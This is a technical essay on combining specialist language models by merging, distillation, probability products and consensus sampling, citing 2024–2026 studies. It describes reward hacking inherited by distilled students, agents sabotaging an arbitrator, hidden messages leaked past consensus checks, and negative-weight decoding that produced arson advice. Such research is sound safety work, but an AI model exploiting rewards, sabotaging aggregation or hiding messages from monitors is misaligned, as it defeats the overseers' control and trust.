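Instead of merging several models, a builder can train one model on a mixture of the data used to train them. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These goals can conflict, since a model trained to be helpful may give harmful instructions and one trained to be harmless may give dishonest answers. The comparison covered 12 ways of merging models and three ways of mixing data, using ten preference datasets and two families of language models.

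Merging did better overall. The researchers' merging method, RESM, improved on data mixing by 2–5% and on earlier merging methods by 1–3%. It starts with each specialist's task vector, which is the difference between the specialist's weights and the starting model's. In each layer, RESM splits this difference into separate directions of change and keeps the strongest. It gives more influence to models with a greater number of unusually large changes in that layer, on the theory that many of the small changes are noise.

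Yang and colleagues merged 3, 6, 9 and 12 models, using one to four versions of each specialist trained with different settings. Filtering out noise helped more as the number of models grew, which they interpret as noise building up. This is probably because the merging method in this test added the task vectors instead of averaging them. Adding J independent errors of equal variance multiplies the variance by J, whereas averaging them reduces it.

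### Teaching one student from many specialists

Several language models released in 2026 combine specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation:

1. Engineers train several specialists from a common starting model, each on its own rewards.
2. A student, usually another copy of the starting model, writes an answer to a prompt.
3. The system sends the answer to the specialist for that prompt's domain, such as mathematics.
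4. For each token in the answer, the specialist calculates how likely it would have been to write that token at that point.
5. Training makes a token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the specialist gave it a lower one.

"On-policy" means the student learns from its own output. A student that only copied the specialists' answers would never learn to recover from its own mistakes.

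The signal for the token yₜ is

dₜ = log(specialist's probability of yₜ) − log(student's probability of yₜ).

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.6, the signal is ln 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.05, the signal is about −1.4.

Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters that learned from seven specialists. Six trained by reinforcement learning, and the seventh, for software engineering, learned from successful examples. The developers did not train one model on every reward because "mixing unrelated reward surfaces couples otherwise distinct failure modes". The specialists' rewards differ widely:

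- The tool-use specialist gets 1 if it completes a task in a computer terminal and 0 if it fails.
- The professional-work specialist gets 1 if an AI judge prefers its document to a reference, 0 if the judge prefers the reference and 0.5 for a tie.
- The long-context specialist gets 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial one, 0.333 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer.

During distillation, the engineers switch off all these rewards. The student minimises

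loss = −average over tokens of [wₜ × dₜ × log(student's probability of yₜ)],

with dₜ held fixed during each update. The factor wₜ corrects for small differences between the version of the student that wrote the answer and the version in training, and is 0 where the difference is too large.

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model with twelve specialists. They include specialists in mathematics, coding, search, human preference and safety, and each prompt goes to exactly one of them. The loss compares the student's and specialist's probabilities for all 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary, not just the one the student wrote. If the student gives token v a probability of p(v) and the specialist gives it q(v), the loss at each position is the reverse KL divergence,

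sum over all v of p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v)).

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5 each while the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.51. Motif 3's method gives a signal of 0.59 or −1.61, depending on which token the student wrote. These average to −0.51, the negative of the divergence, so the methods agree on average, but the calculation over the full vocabulary has less noise.

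### What happens to a specialist's faults

Routing prevents the specialists from correcting each other's faults. Suppose the four options are possible answers to a coding prompt, and agent 1 is the coding specialist. The student learns to imitate agent 1, so it learns to choose X1. Agents 2 and 3 would both score X1 at 0, but the system never sends them the answer. Within each domain, the student follows one agent, so that agent's errors are not reduced by averaging or voting across the specialists.

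This is inferred from the loss, not measured, but other work supports it. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* that a student minimises this kind of loss by copying the specialist's probabilities exactly. The student therefore copies what the specialist learned from its reward, along with the preferences the specialist already had and the effects of its limited ability.

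Upstage argues that distillation without a reward leaves "no reward-hacking surface". Without a checker, the student can't discover new ways to exploit one. But Upstage also says it can leave out the rewards because each specialist's reward is "already implicit in its distribution". If so, that distribution also reflects any exploits the specialist learned from the reward.

Motif 3's chat specialist shows how this could happen. On Korean prompts, an answer that passes every quality check gets a reward of 0.5 if it is under 256 tokens, 1 from 256 to 511 tokens, 1.5 from 512 to 1,023 tokens, and 1 above that. A complete 100-token answer therefore gets a third of the reward for an answer padded to 600 tokens. If the specialist learned to pad simple answers, the student would learn to pad them too, because no other specialist judges its answers to those prompts. Motif Technologies intended the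 bonus to control length and reports that this training improved instruction following in both Korean and English.

The student often copies a specialist's skills only partly, so it may copy the specialist's faults only partly too. A fault can also spread or fade as the student trains on other domains, because learning from each specialist changes the same weights in the student. Neither effect depends on another specialist detecting the fault, so a builder can't count on either effect to correct it.

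In Solar Open 2, only one specialist handles each answer, so the specialists' total computation does not grow with their number. Sending every answer to all twelve would bring in the missing opinions but take about twelve times as much computation.

Park and colleagues propose an alternative in which the specialist influences how fast the student learns but does not serve as its target. The student trains on an automatic checker's reward, which produces an update g. The method also computes a direction d of length 1, in which the specialist's own training changed its preferences. It then enlarges the part of g that lies along d:

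new update = g + λ(d · g)d.

If g is (3, 1), d is (1, 0) and λ is 1, the new update is (6, 1). If g is zero, the student does not change, whatever d is. The update therefore can't train the student towards a specialist's fault that earns no reward. The checker's faults remain. If the specialist learned an exploit from the same checker, g and d could both point towards it, and the student would learn it faster.

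In one test, four specialists with 4 billion parameters apiece guided a student with 8 billion. The student needed 55% fewer updates to match the specialists than a student trained only on the checkers' rewards, and it eventually outperformed all four.

### Several teachers on the same prompt

Routing sends each prompt to one specialist teacher, so a builder needs another way to combine teachers when several rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, apply to the same answer. *SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) averages the teachers' probabilities at every token.

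The method addresses a weakness of GDPO, which standardises each reward separately. Small models were trained to call software tools, with one reward from −3 to 3 for accuracy and another of 0 or 1 for following the required format. In most groups of answers, every answer got the same format score, so the standardised score gave the model nothing to learn from. The accuracy reward nearly always differed between answers, so it dominated training.

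SMOPD first trains two teachers from the same model. One gives accuracy a weight of 0.9 and format 0.1, and the other reverses the weights. The student then writes its own answers and minimises

loss = balanced-reward loss + λ × (sum over tokens of the KL divergence from the teachers' average to the student).

The balanced-reward loss comes from ordinary reinforcement learning with equal weights on the two rewards. The method's divergence runs in the opposite direction from Solar Open 2's, so it penalises the student for assigning low probability to any token that either teacher strongly favours. To save computation, the method uses only the 16 most likely tokens at each position.

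In a test with only 80 prompts, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave 8.8% of its answers in the right format when trained with GDPO and 97.5% when trained with SMOPD. The format teacher also reached 97.5%, and its combined score for accuracy and format was slightly higher than the SMOPD student's (2.746 against 2.740). The student did better on a separate set of tool-use problems, solving 87.1%, compared with 83.6% for GDPO, 80.9% for the accuracy teacher and 80.2% for the format teacher. A 3-billion-parameter model learned the format without SMOPD, so the method made little difference there.

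The helpfulness and harmlessness experiments are a better test of combining because neither teacher was good at both. The table gives the average of the two scores over three sets of prompts:

| Method | Qwen2.5, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama-3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness teacher | 5.511 | 5.500 | 5.308 |
| Harmlessness teacher | 5.620 | 5.522 | 5.242 |
| GDPO | 5.598 | 5.498 | 5.583 |
| GD²PO, which discounts answers on which the rewards conflict | 5.650 | 5.571 | 5.605 |
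| SMOPD | 5.669 | 5.646 | 5.590 |

The student beat both of its teachers on every model, although GD²PO did slightly better than the student on Llama. Both imitation and the balanced reward contributed to the student's gains. In a variant of the 7B experiment, the student scored 5.639 with the balanced reward and 5.544 without it.

The four-option example suggests why the balanced reward matters. If each agent gives every option a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, it gives its own exploit 88% and A 12%. Averaging the three agents' probabilities lowers each exploit to about 29% but leaves A at 12%, so a student that copied the average would still choose an exploit 88% of the time. The balanced reward scores A at 10 and each exploit at 4, which pushes the student towards A. It can't help with option C, because the teachers and the balanced reward all score C above A.

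The experiments could not detect faults like C either, because Wang, Bao and colleagues scored helpfulness and harmlessness with the same two reward models they used in training.

### When one specialist's feedback drowns out another's

Routing determines which specialist corrects an answer, but not how much that correction changes the student. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Teacher Assignment* that one specialist can dominate even when every domain has the same number of prompts. They trained specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following from Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, then distilled the specialists of each size into a student of that size.

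In the first batch, the instruction-following signals were 2.3 to 4.4 times as spread out as all the signals together, while the mathematics signals were about half as spread out. A wider spread can let one objective dominate training, just as a larger reward scale can. Instruction following supplied only about 1% of the tokens, but for the 4B student at the start of training, it accounted for 94% of the gradient, the combined push on the student's weights.

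Domain-normalised distillation, their remedy, multiplies every signal in a domain by

spread of all signals / spread of that domain's signals,

limited to the range from 0.25 to 4. If the overall spread is 1, a mathematics spread of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 2. An instruction-following spread of 4.4 would give 0.23, which the limit raises to 0.25.

The table gives accuracy in percent on mathematics and on all six tests:

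| Method | Maths, 9B | Maths, 4B | Maths, 2B | All, 9B | All, 4B | All, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 60.2 | 52.2 | 17.6 | 57.1 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| Mathematics specialist | 64.6 | 54.2 | 22.1 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 26.7 |
| Routed distillation | 59.3 | 50.2 | 17.0 | 58.4 | 50.3 | 26.6 |
| Average of all specialists on every prompt | 61.5 | 52.3 | 19.9 | 58.0 | 49.6 | 26.9 |
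| Domain-normalised distillation | 63.3 | 54.0 | 20.7 | 59.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 |
| Averaged weights | 63.9 | 54.5 | 20.7 | 58.9 | 51.2 | 28.2 |
| Summed task vectors | 63.9 | 53.8 | 24.4 | 60.5 | 53.2 | 32.7 |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 64.5 | 55.6 | 23.1 | 62.6 | 55.9 | 32.9 |

Under ordinary routing, the students ended up slightly worse at mathematics than when they started. Normalising recovered most of the loss, mainly by weakening the instruction-following feedback. At 4B, reducing that feedback to a quarter raised the overall score by 1.8 points, compared with 1.2 for doubling the mathematics feedback and 2.2 for the full method. At 2B, the corresponding gains were 2.2, 0.3 and 2.4. A specialist's feedback can therefore harm performance in another's domain, even when routing limits that feedback to the specialist's own prompts.

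Consulting all the specialists on every prompt changed the overall score by less than a point compared with routing. That is a small loss of skill for a builder who wants the specialists to check one another, but the experiment did not test whether consulting them all removed any exploits.

Whether normalising helps depends on the setup. Li, Jiang and colleagues found no clear gain from it in an earlier comparison on a Qwen3 model. Two simpler methods, summing task vectors and fine-tuning on the specialists' answers, also scored higher overall than normalised distillation, though fine-tuning used different amounts of text and computation.

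### Specialists that have moved far from the student

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, suggest that simple merging succeeds mainly when specialists stay close to their starting point. Reinforcement learning in a single domain tends to keep them close. Their own six specialists first went through large-scale fine-tuning on examples, which moved them much further. Together they averaged 73.67 on tests in their own domains, compared with 70.10 for the model they started from. The table gives the share of this 3.57-point gain that each merged model recovered:

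| Method | Gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on specialists' correct answers | 10.7% |
| Averaged weights | 24.1% |
| Basic routed distillation | 30.0% |
| Summed task vectors, at half strength | 37.1% |
| TIES, which resolves conflicts between task vectors | 42.3% |
| IM-MOPD, which combines merging and distillation | 79.8% |
| Branch and Consolidate | 97.0% |

The averaged model was worse than the starting model at general reasoning and at business tasks that required using tools. To see why, the researchers gradually moved the starting model's weights towards each specialist's. Business understanding improved early, but the other two skills improved little, or declined, until the weights were close to the specialist's. In an equal average of the starting model and six specialists, each model contributes only a seventh. Averaging might dilute an exploit in the same way, but there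 is no obvious reason it would dilute exploits more than useful skills.

Liang and colleagues therefore use weight averaging only as a starting point for distillation. They train the student on prompts where a specialist succeeds and the original model fails, and give each specialist equal weight in the loss. A frozen copy of the averaged model serves as an extra teacher to limit how far the student moves. A short second stage then trains any skill that still lags. Before that stage, the method recovered 91.3% of the gain. Starting from the original model instead of the average reduced this to 71.4%, and removing the extra teacher reduced it to 60.8%.

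They also adapted the method of Li, Jiang and colleagues to adjust each specialist's influence by the spread of its feedback. This recovered 78.8%, less than equal weighting did, so a wide spread does not always mean that a specialist has too much influence.

Their choice of prompts could also preserve the specialists' faults. An AI judge decides whether each specialist's answer succeeds, so an exploit that fools the judge would count as a success. Training would then include more prompts on which that exploit works.

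## Combining output probabilities and declining to act

A single merged model takes little compute to run, but the arbitrator can no longer compare the agents' outputs before acting. If the agents stay separate, the arbitrator can combine the probabilities they assign to each possible action or answer. It can also decline to act when the agents have too little in common.

### Mixtures and products

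If agent i gives option y the probability pᵢ(y), the two simplest ways to combine J agents are

mixture: p(y) = (p₁(y) + … + p_J(y)) / J

product: p(y) ∝ (p₁(y) × … × p_J(y))^(1/J).

A mixture averages the agents' probabilities, which is equivalent to choosing an agent at random for each action and sampling from its probabilities. A product averages the logarithms of the probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If one agent gives an option a high probability, the option can get a large share of the mixture, but a very low probability from one agent can almost remove it from the product.

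Suppose again that each agent in the four-option example chooses an option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so that it takes A 12% of the time. The mixture does the same. In the product, each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its mean score, so A's share is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 3e⁴), or 99%. The table also includes a third rule, which takes the lowest probability that any agent gives an option and then rescales:

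| Rule | A | X1 to X3 | A, after adding C | X1 to X3, after adding C | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 12% | 88% | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| Product | 99% | 0.7% | 27% | 0.2% | 73% |
| Minimum | 99.99% | 0.01% | 27% | 0.004% | 73% |

All three rules fail on option C, which every agent scores at 11. The mixture takes C least often, but only because it usually takes one of the other exploits.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places the three rules in one family. Each rule raises the agents' probabilities to a power τ, averages them and takes the τ-th root. The mixture has τ = 1, the product is the limit as τ approaches 0, and the minimum is the limit as τ approaches −∞. In the paper's text-generation experiments, which combined prompts and models, the product and similar rules consistently beat the mixture. Those experiments measured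 output quality, not resistance to exploits.

The product reduces the probability of an exploit that only one agent favors, but doesn't rule it out. Suppose two agents start from the same model, and training makes a token nine times as likely for one of them and leaves its probability unchanged for the other. A result in *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) implies that the token is five times as likely as before under the mixture and at least three times as likely under the product. The product works well in the four-option example because, for each exploit, the other agents give A a much higher probability. It would offer much less protection if they gave A and the exploit equal probability.

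### Why a product can replace retraining

Multiplying policies can give the same result as training on a merged reward. As explained earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β is proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β). Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, built a method on this fact, called multi-objective decoding. If each policy πᵢ is the best one for its own reward Rᵢ, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1, then

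π₁(y)^w₁ × … × π_J(y)^w_J ∝ π_ref(y) × exp((w₁R₁(y) + … + w_J R_J(y))/β).

The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. A builder can therefore train one policy per reward and then try any weights without further training.

The agents in the four-option example behave like policies trained with β = 1 from a reference model that chooses every option equally often. Their product is the policy that training on the mean reward would have produced, so it has the same preference for C.

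The result depends on several conditions:

- All the policies start from the same reference model. Otherwise the product also blends the reference models.
- They use the same β. Halving β for one agent has the same effect as doubling its reward. Reward scale therefore matters here too, and multiplying agent 1's rewards by 20 before training would make the product select X1.
- Each policy is close to the best one for its reward. If every log-probability is within L of its ideal value, Shi and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 2e^C × L, where C limits how far the policies are from the reference model.
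- The models divide text into the same tokens, because the arbitrator multiplies their probabilities one token at a time.

The penalty is also essential because, without it, each agent puts all its probability on its favourite option and reveals nothing about the rest. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two agents have opposite favourites, and there are two possible compromises. Both agents value one compromise at 0.5 and the other at 0. Their policies are the same whichever compromise is the good one, so no way of combining the policies can reliably find it.

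Every model assigns a log-probability to each possible next token, and the arbitrator picks the token with the highest weighted sum. Shi and colleagues tested this on copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model trained separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, their method scored 12.8% more reward overall than rewarded soups, which averages the models' parameters. Retraining on the merged reward balanced harmlessness and humour better. Reward models graded the results, as in the tests of rewarded soups.

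Another test combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general answer quality. The three models had no common reference model, so the proof didn't apply. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on coding and 0.6 on toxicity, compared with 41.7 and 5 for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, the coding score fell to 22.0, lower than any of the three models scored alone.

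The weights can also be negative, which lets an operator use a model trained for safety to make the combined output less safe, without training an unsafe model. Shi and colleagues combined a model trained on the better of two answers with one trained on the safer. Changing the weights from 1 and 0 to 5 and −4 lowered the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −14.9, and the combined model gave enthusiastic advice on arson.

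*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines policies during training. Its method, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each reward and a shared negative policy that learns to produce answers that fail at least one reward. The combined policy multiplies the positive policies' probabilities together and divides by the negative policy's. The positive and negative policies all use the same model, each with its own learned prefix. The combined policy generates the answers for the next round of training.

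On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, PRISM gave answers that were both correct and in the required format 28.4%, 25.7% and 28.6% of the time with three small models, compared with 9.6%, 21.4% and 27.5% for the best methods that merged the rewards. Most of the gain with the first model came from better formatting. In the four-option example, the negative policy should make X1, X2 and X3 less likely, because two agents score each of them at 0, but not C, which scores well on every reward.

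### Agreement on tokens and on whole answers

The proof behind multi-objective decoding applies to whole answers, but the arbitrator combines probabilities token by token, which can give a different result. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) shows this with two models that write two-token answers. Both models start with token 0 with probability 3/8 and token 1 with probability 5/8. After token 0, both choose evenly between two endings. After token 1, each model gives 90% probability to one ending, but they favour different endings.

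Under the whole-answer product, each answer that begins with 0 scores 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/16. Each answer that begins with 1 scores 5/8 × √(0.9 × 0.1), which is also 3/16. All four answers are therefore equally likely, and half of sampled answers should begin with 1. The token-level method begins with 1 in 5/8 of cases, because the models agree on the first token and the method doesn't yet account for their later disagreement. Similarly, agents that agree on the first steps of a plan could start down a path where each favours a different exploit.

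Chan and colleagues found a similar problem when they combined GPT-2's output probabilities for the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the probabilities token by token gave too much probability to vague endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". They also multiplied the probabilities of whole answers, and compared both products with the model's answers to a prompt that asked for a physicist and author. The correlation was 0.96 for the whole-answer product and 0.09 for the token-by-token product.

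One correction is to generate several complete answers and favour those on which the models agreed throughout. At each token, the arbitrator multiplies the models' probabilities for each option and records the sum of these products before rescaling them. This sum is lower when the models disagree. Multiplying the sums for all the tokens in an answer gives its agreement score. The arbitrator starts with the first answer and considers the others in turn. It always switches to an answer with a higher score. If the score is lower, it switches with a probability equal to the new score divided by the current answer's score. In the two-token example, considering one extra answer reduces the share of answers that begin with 1 from 62.5% to 53.1%.

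Kurennoy and colleagues tested this correction on grade-school mathematics, combining a specialist in accuracy with a specialist in brevity. Generating three answers to each question raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points and shortened the answers by 11 to 26 tokens. With specialists in helpfulness and harmlessness, generating 17 answers per prompt made the chosen answer more harmless but less helpful, and the weighted score fell for two of the three weightings. Getting closer to the product therefore doesn't always raise the reward. The number of attempts needed can also grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

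### How consensus sampling works

The product always chooses something, even when the agents have almost nothing in common. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose an arbitrator that can abstain. The builder sets two numbers: s, the number of agents expected to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The arbitrator doesn't need to know which agents are safe, or what an unsafe answer looks like. With k agents, it works as follows:

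1. Pick an agent at random and have it produce an answer, y.
2. Find the probability that each of the k agents would have produced y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If y fails this test, start again. After R failures, abstain.

In the four-option example with s = 2 and R = 10, every agent gives A the same probability, 0.119, so the two averages are equal and the arbitrator always accepts A. For X1, the two lowest probabilities are both about 0.0000054, while the average of all three is 0.294, so the arbitrator accepts X1 only about once in every 54,000 times an agent proposes it.

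The system therefore abstains almost exactly when all ten attempts produce exploits, which happens 0.88¹⁰ = 28% of the time. It takes A 72% of the time and one of the three exploits about 0.01% of the time. Raising R to 30 would reduce the abstention rate to 2%.

If the agents can also choose C, an exploit they share, the system takes C 72% of the time, takes A 26% of the time, and abstains 2% of the time. It rarely abstains because C gives the agents more in common. A low abstention rate is therefore not evidence that the answers are safe.

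### Why the risk is limited

Let f(y) be the average of all k agents' probabilities of producing y, and let g(y) be the average of the s lowest. An attempt produces y with probability f(y), and the arbitrator accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y). Each attempt therefore results in the system answering y with probability f(y) × g(y)/f(y) = g(y).

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all possible answers. Each attempt succeeds with probability Z, so the probability of abstaining is

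(1 − Z)^R.

Now take any set of unsafe answers. Over R attempts, the chance of giving one of them is at most R times the sum of g(y) over the set. For each answer, the s lowest probabilities have an average no higher than that of any fixed group of s agents, including the s agents least likely to give an unsafe answer. This proves that

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest agents.

The proof holds for any unsafe set, so we can apply it to each exploit separately. Putting all three exploits in one set makes the guarantee useless, because every agent then has a risk of 88%. For X1 alone, the two safest agents have an average risk of 0.0000054, which gives a limit of 0.000054. The limits for the three exploits add up to 0.00016. A group can therefore be safe even if every agent in it is usually unsafe, provided that no two agents have the same exploit.

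The guarantee also covers agents that try to sabotage the system. Suppose agent 3 changes its score for A from 10 to −20. The product now takes A only 0.6% of the time and an exploit otherwise. Consensus sampling abstains more often, 54% of the time, but takes A in nearly all the remaining cases.

Sabotage can't raise abstention any further in this example. The overlap of two agents is the sum, over all answers, of the lower of their two probabilities. Kalai and colleagues prove that with three agents and s = 2, Z is at least half the overlap of any two agents. Agents 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.119, so Z is at least about 0.06, whatever agent 3 does. A similar limit applies to larger groups if more than half the agents are safe.

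Kalai and colleagues also prove that any rule that abstains less often has a higher worst-case risk relative to the safe agents. In effect, the unsafe agents can only choose one of R answers drawn from the safe agents, or none. An unsafe agent can therefore use one answer to leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information, or about 3.5 bits for R = 10.

### Experiments with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on hidden messages because inspecting an output may not reveal them. In one simulation, the answers were strings of 64 bits. One safe source produced every string with equal probability, and the other slightly favoured 1s over 0s. An unsafe source hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits in its strings. The method suppressed long secrets much better than short ones. A safe source reproduces a one-bit secret half the time by chance, so the arbitrator has little basis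 for rejecting a string that contains one.

In the other experiment, an image model produced pictures for 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary copies of the model, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each picture. A mixture would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4.

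This test was easy because the two ordinary sources were identical, so they overlapped completely, and the unsafe source gave zero probability to every picture but its own. Z is then about one half, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The results are consistent with those rates, given the sampling error expected from only 30 prompts. The small sample also means that the 95% interval for the rate of hidden messages runs from 0 to 12%.

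### When good agents have little overlap

Two good language models can agree on the substance of an answer and still almost never word it the same way. Suppose their reports differ only in 100 independent choices between two wordings, and for each choice one model picks the first wording 60% of the time and the other 40%. The overlap between their probability distributions is 0.8 for a single choice but only about 0.04 for the whole report. If a third model never writes any report that the first two could write, consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 10 attempts would abstain 80% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about 104 attempts, which would also make the limit on risk about ten times as high.

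Narang and colleagues trained two copies of a language model to end every answer with a joke. One copy also learned to begin its answers with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, because each copy began almost every answer with a prefix the other didn't use.

An alternative applies the minimum rule to each token instead of the whole answer. When the models disagree about a prefix, the arbitrator can drop it and keep the rest of the answer. This kept the joke in 305 of 320 answers and produced no prefixes. A new model trained on these answers gave almost the same results, so a builder needs to run several models only while preparing the training data. However, the risk guarantee for consensus sampling doesn't carry over, because rescaling the probabilities at every token can repeatedly increase a small risk.

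Training with a weak KL penalty also reduces overlap, so consensus sampling is poorly suited to agents trained to be decisive. In the four-option example, if β were 0.1 instead of 1, each agent would give A a probability of about two in a billion, and consensus sampling would almost always abstain.

Kalai and colleagues suggest increasing overlap by steering the models towards a common way of answering. For example, several large models could give short hints to a small, trusted model, which would write the answer. Overlap is also higher when there are few possible answers, as with a yes-or-no decision or an agent's choice among four directions.

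For questions with short answers, a system can check whether the agents agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested this with four models from different families. On MATH-500, answering only when all four agreed raised accuracy from 95.6% to 99.5%, and the panel still answered 85% of the problems. On OlympiadBench, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 92.5%, but the panel answered only 53%. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, unanimous answers were right only 77% and 70% of the time, because the models shared errors.

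Challenging the agents with counter-evidence can reveal some of these shared errors. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical questions, counter-evidence overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

### Losing a lone correct answer

Consensus sampling can't distinguish an exploit from a good answer that only one agent has found. If X1 had a true value of 20 instead of 0, the arbitrator would still reject it almost every time. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because a lone "genius" could also be the malicious agent. Their example is a random-number generator that US authorities adopted as a standard and later turned out to contain a deliberate back door.

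The agent that disagrees with the others may also be the only one that has detected a danger. In the earlier example of overtaking a lorry, only the third agent's reward penalises collisions. Under the same exponential rule, the first two agents each overtake 73% of the time and the third never does. With s = 2, consensus sampling overtakes 58% of the time, because two agents are enough to support it. With s = 1, the third agent can block overtaking by itself, and the system waits 96% of the time and abstains otherwise. A system that multiplies the agents' probabilities also waits almost every time.

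Lowering s therefore protects against faults that more of the agents share, but it also lets fewer agents block a good answer. Narang and colleagues measured this trade-off with a quorum, which gives each token the highest probability that at least q models meet or exceed. When three of four models had learned to add a joke, requiring all four to agree removed the joke from all 128 answers, while a quorum of three kept it in 104. But in a test on medical advice, a quorum of three gave 1 bad answer in 80 when one of the four models had been trained on bad advice, 13 when two had, and 36 when three had.

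### When doing nothing is harmful

The guarantee assumes that abstaining is safe. This is reasonable for a chatbot that can decline a question, but a delivery drone that stops choosing actions in mid-air may crash. The chance of abstaining at least once also grows with the length of the task. A system that abstains on 2% of decisions has a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20. The limit on risk applies to each decision separately, so the total risk can grow over a long task too.

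The value of abstaining depends on what happens next. In the four-option example, consensus sampling earns 10 when it takes A. If doing nothing is worth 0, its average is 7.2, compared with 9.9 for the product and 1.2 for the mixture. If doing nothing is worth −30, its average falls to −1.2, and following a randomly chosen agent would be better. The product has the highest average here because nobody is sabotaging the agents. Consensus sampling is more useful when a builder suspects that one of the agents can't be trusted.

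Designers therefore need to choose a fallback before they deploy the system, such as landing the drone, asking a person or handing control to a simple, well-tested policy. The fallback needs its own testing, because an agent whose objective favors the fallback may be able to trigger it by disagreeing with the others.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that never abstains. After R failed attempts, it returns one of the answers it has rejected. This adds a term to its limit on risk, equal to the probability that all R attempts fail, (1 − Z)^R, times the probability that the forced answer is unsafe. In the four-option example, the arbitrator never rejects A, so the forced answer is always an exploit. The variant would therefore take an exploit in the 28% of cases where the original method would have abstained.

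The variant's own tests counted abstention as a failure, which made it look much safer than the original method. When fewer than half the models were unsafe, safe models answered 83% of requests under the variant and 20% under the original method. But the original method abstained on 72% of requests, so unsafe models answered only 8%, compared with 17% under the variant. The variant therefore makes sense only where giving no answer is about as bad as giving an unsafe one.

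## Testing whether the errors cancelled

How safe a combination looks depends on what its testers measure, so builders should choose their measures before they see any results. The steps below are in the order a builder would take them.

### Fix an outside measure

The measure has to come from outside the group. Afrin and Shihab proved that disagreement between agents can't reveal an error they all share. The measure could be an answer key, a simulator that records the true objective, or ratings of finished episodes by people who haven't seen the agents' scores. If no exact measure exists, the builder needs two inexact ones whose errors are unrelated. Nobody should use the outside measure to write rewards, train agents or set the arbitrator's weights.

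*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robots' behaviour, recommends scoring every run twice, once with the training checker and once with a panel of checkers that the robot's policy never trained against. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the policy has learned to exploit the checker used in training.

A new panel can still miss the same errors as the old checker. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions, using rewards from an AI judge that marked each answer against a written list of criteria. Three stronger judges from different companies marked the same answers but were not used in training. When the training judge was weak, its scores rose sharply while the outside judges' scores levelled off. A better training judge closed most of that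 gap.

But all of these judges worked from the same criteria. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used those criteria, but preferred the model from before training when they judged without them. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Similarly, a new judge who checks the delivery drone only for speed and caution will miss the noise.

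Combining models has sometimes improved their match with outside measures and sometimes worsened it. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of AI models that rate teaching, found that combining the models made them match the outside measure less well, both when the experimenters gave more weight to models with more teaching expertise and when they counted only unanimous ratings. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) found that weighted combinations of models matched people's answers to opinion surveys better than the best single model did. However, the experimenters fitted the weights to people's answers, so they used the outside measure to build the combination.

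### Choose fair comparisons

A test should compare the combination with at least the best single agent and one agent trained on the merged rewards. All three should get the same total training data, computation and number of attempts at each decision.

| Result for the combination | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Beats the average agent but not the best one | Combining dilutes the bad agents, but choosing the best agent works as well |
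| Beats the best agent but not the merged-reward agent | The objectives correct one another, but separate agents add nothing |
| Beats both | Separate agents help, either because errors cancel or because each agent has an easier task to learn |
| Beats neither | The agents share errors, some are too weak, or the aggregation rule is poor |

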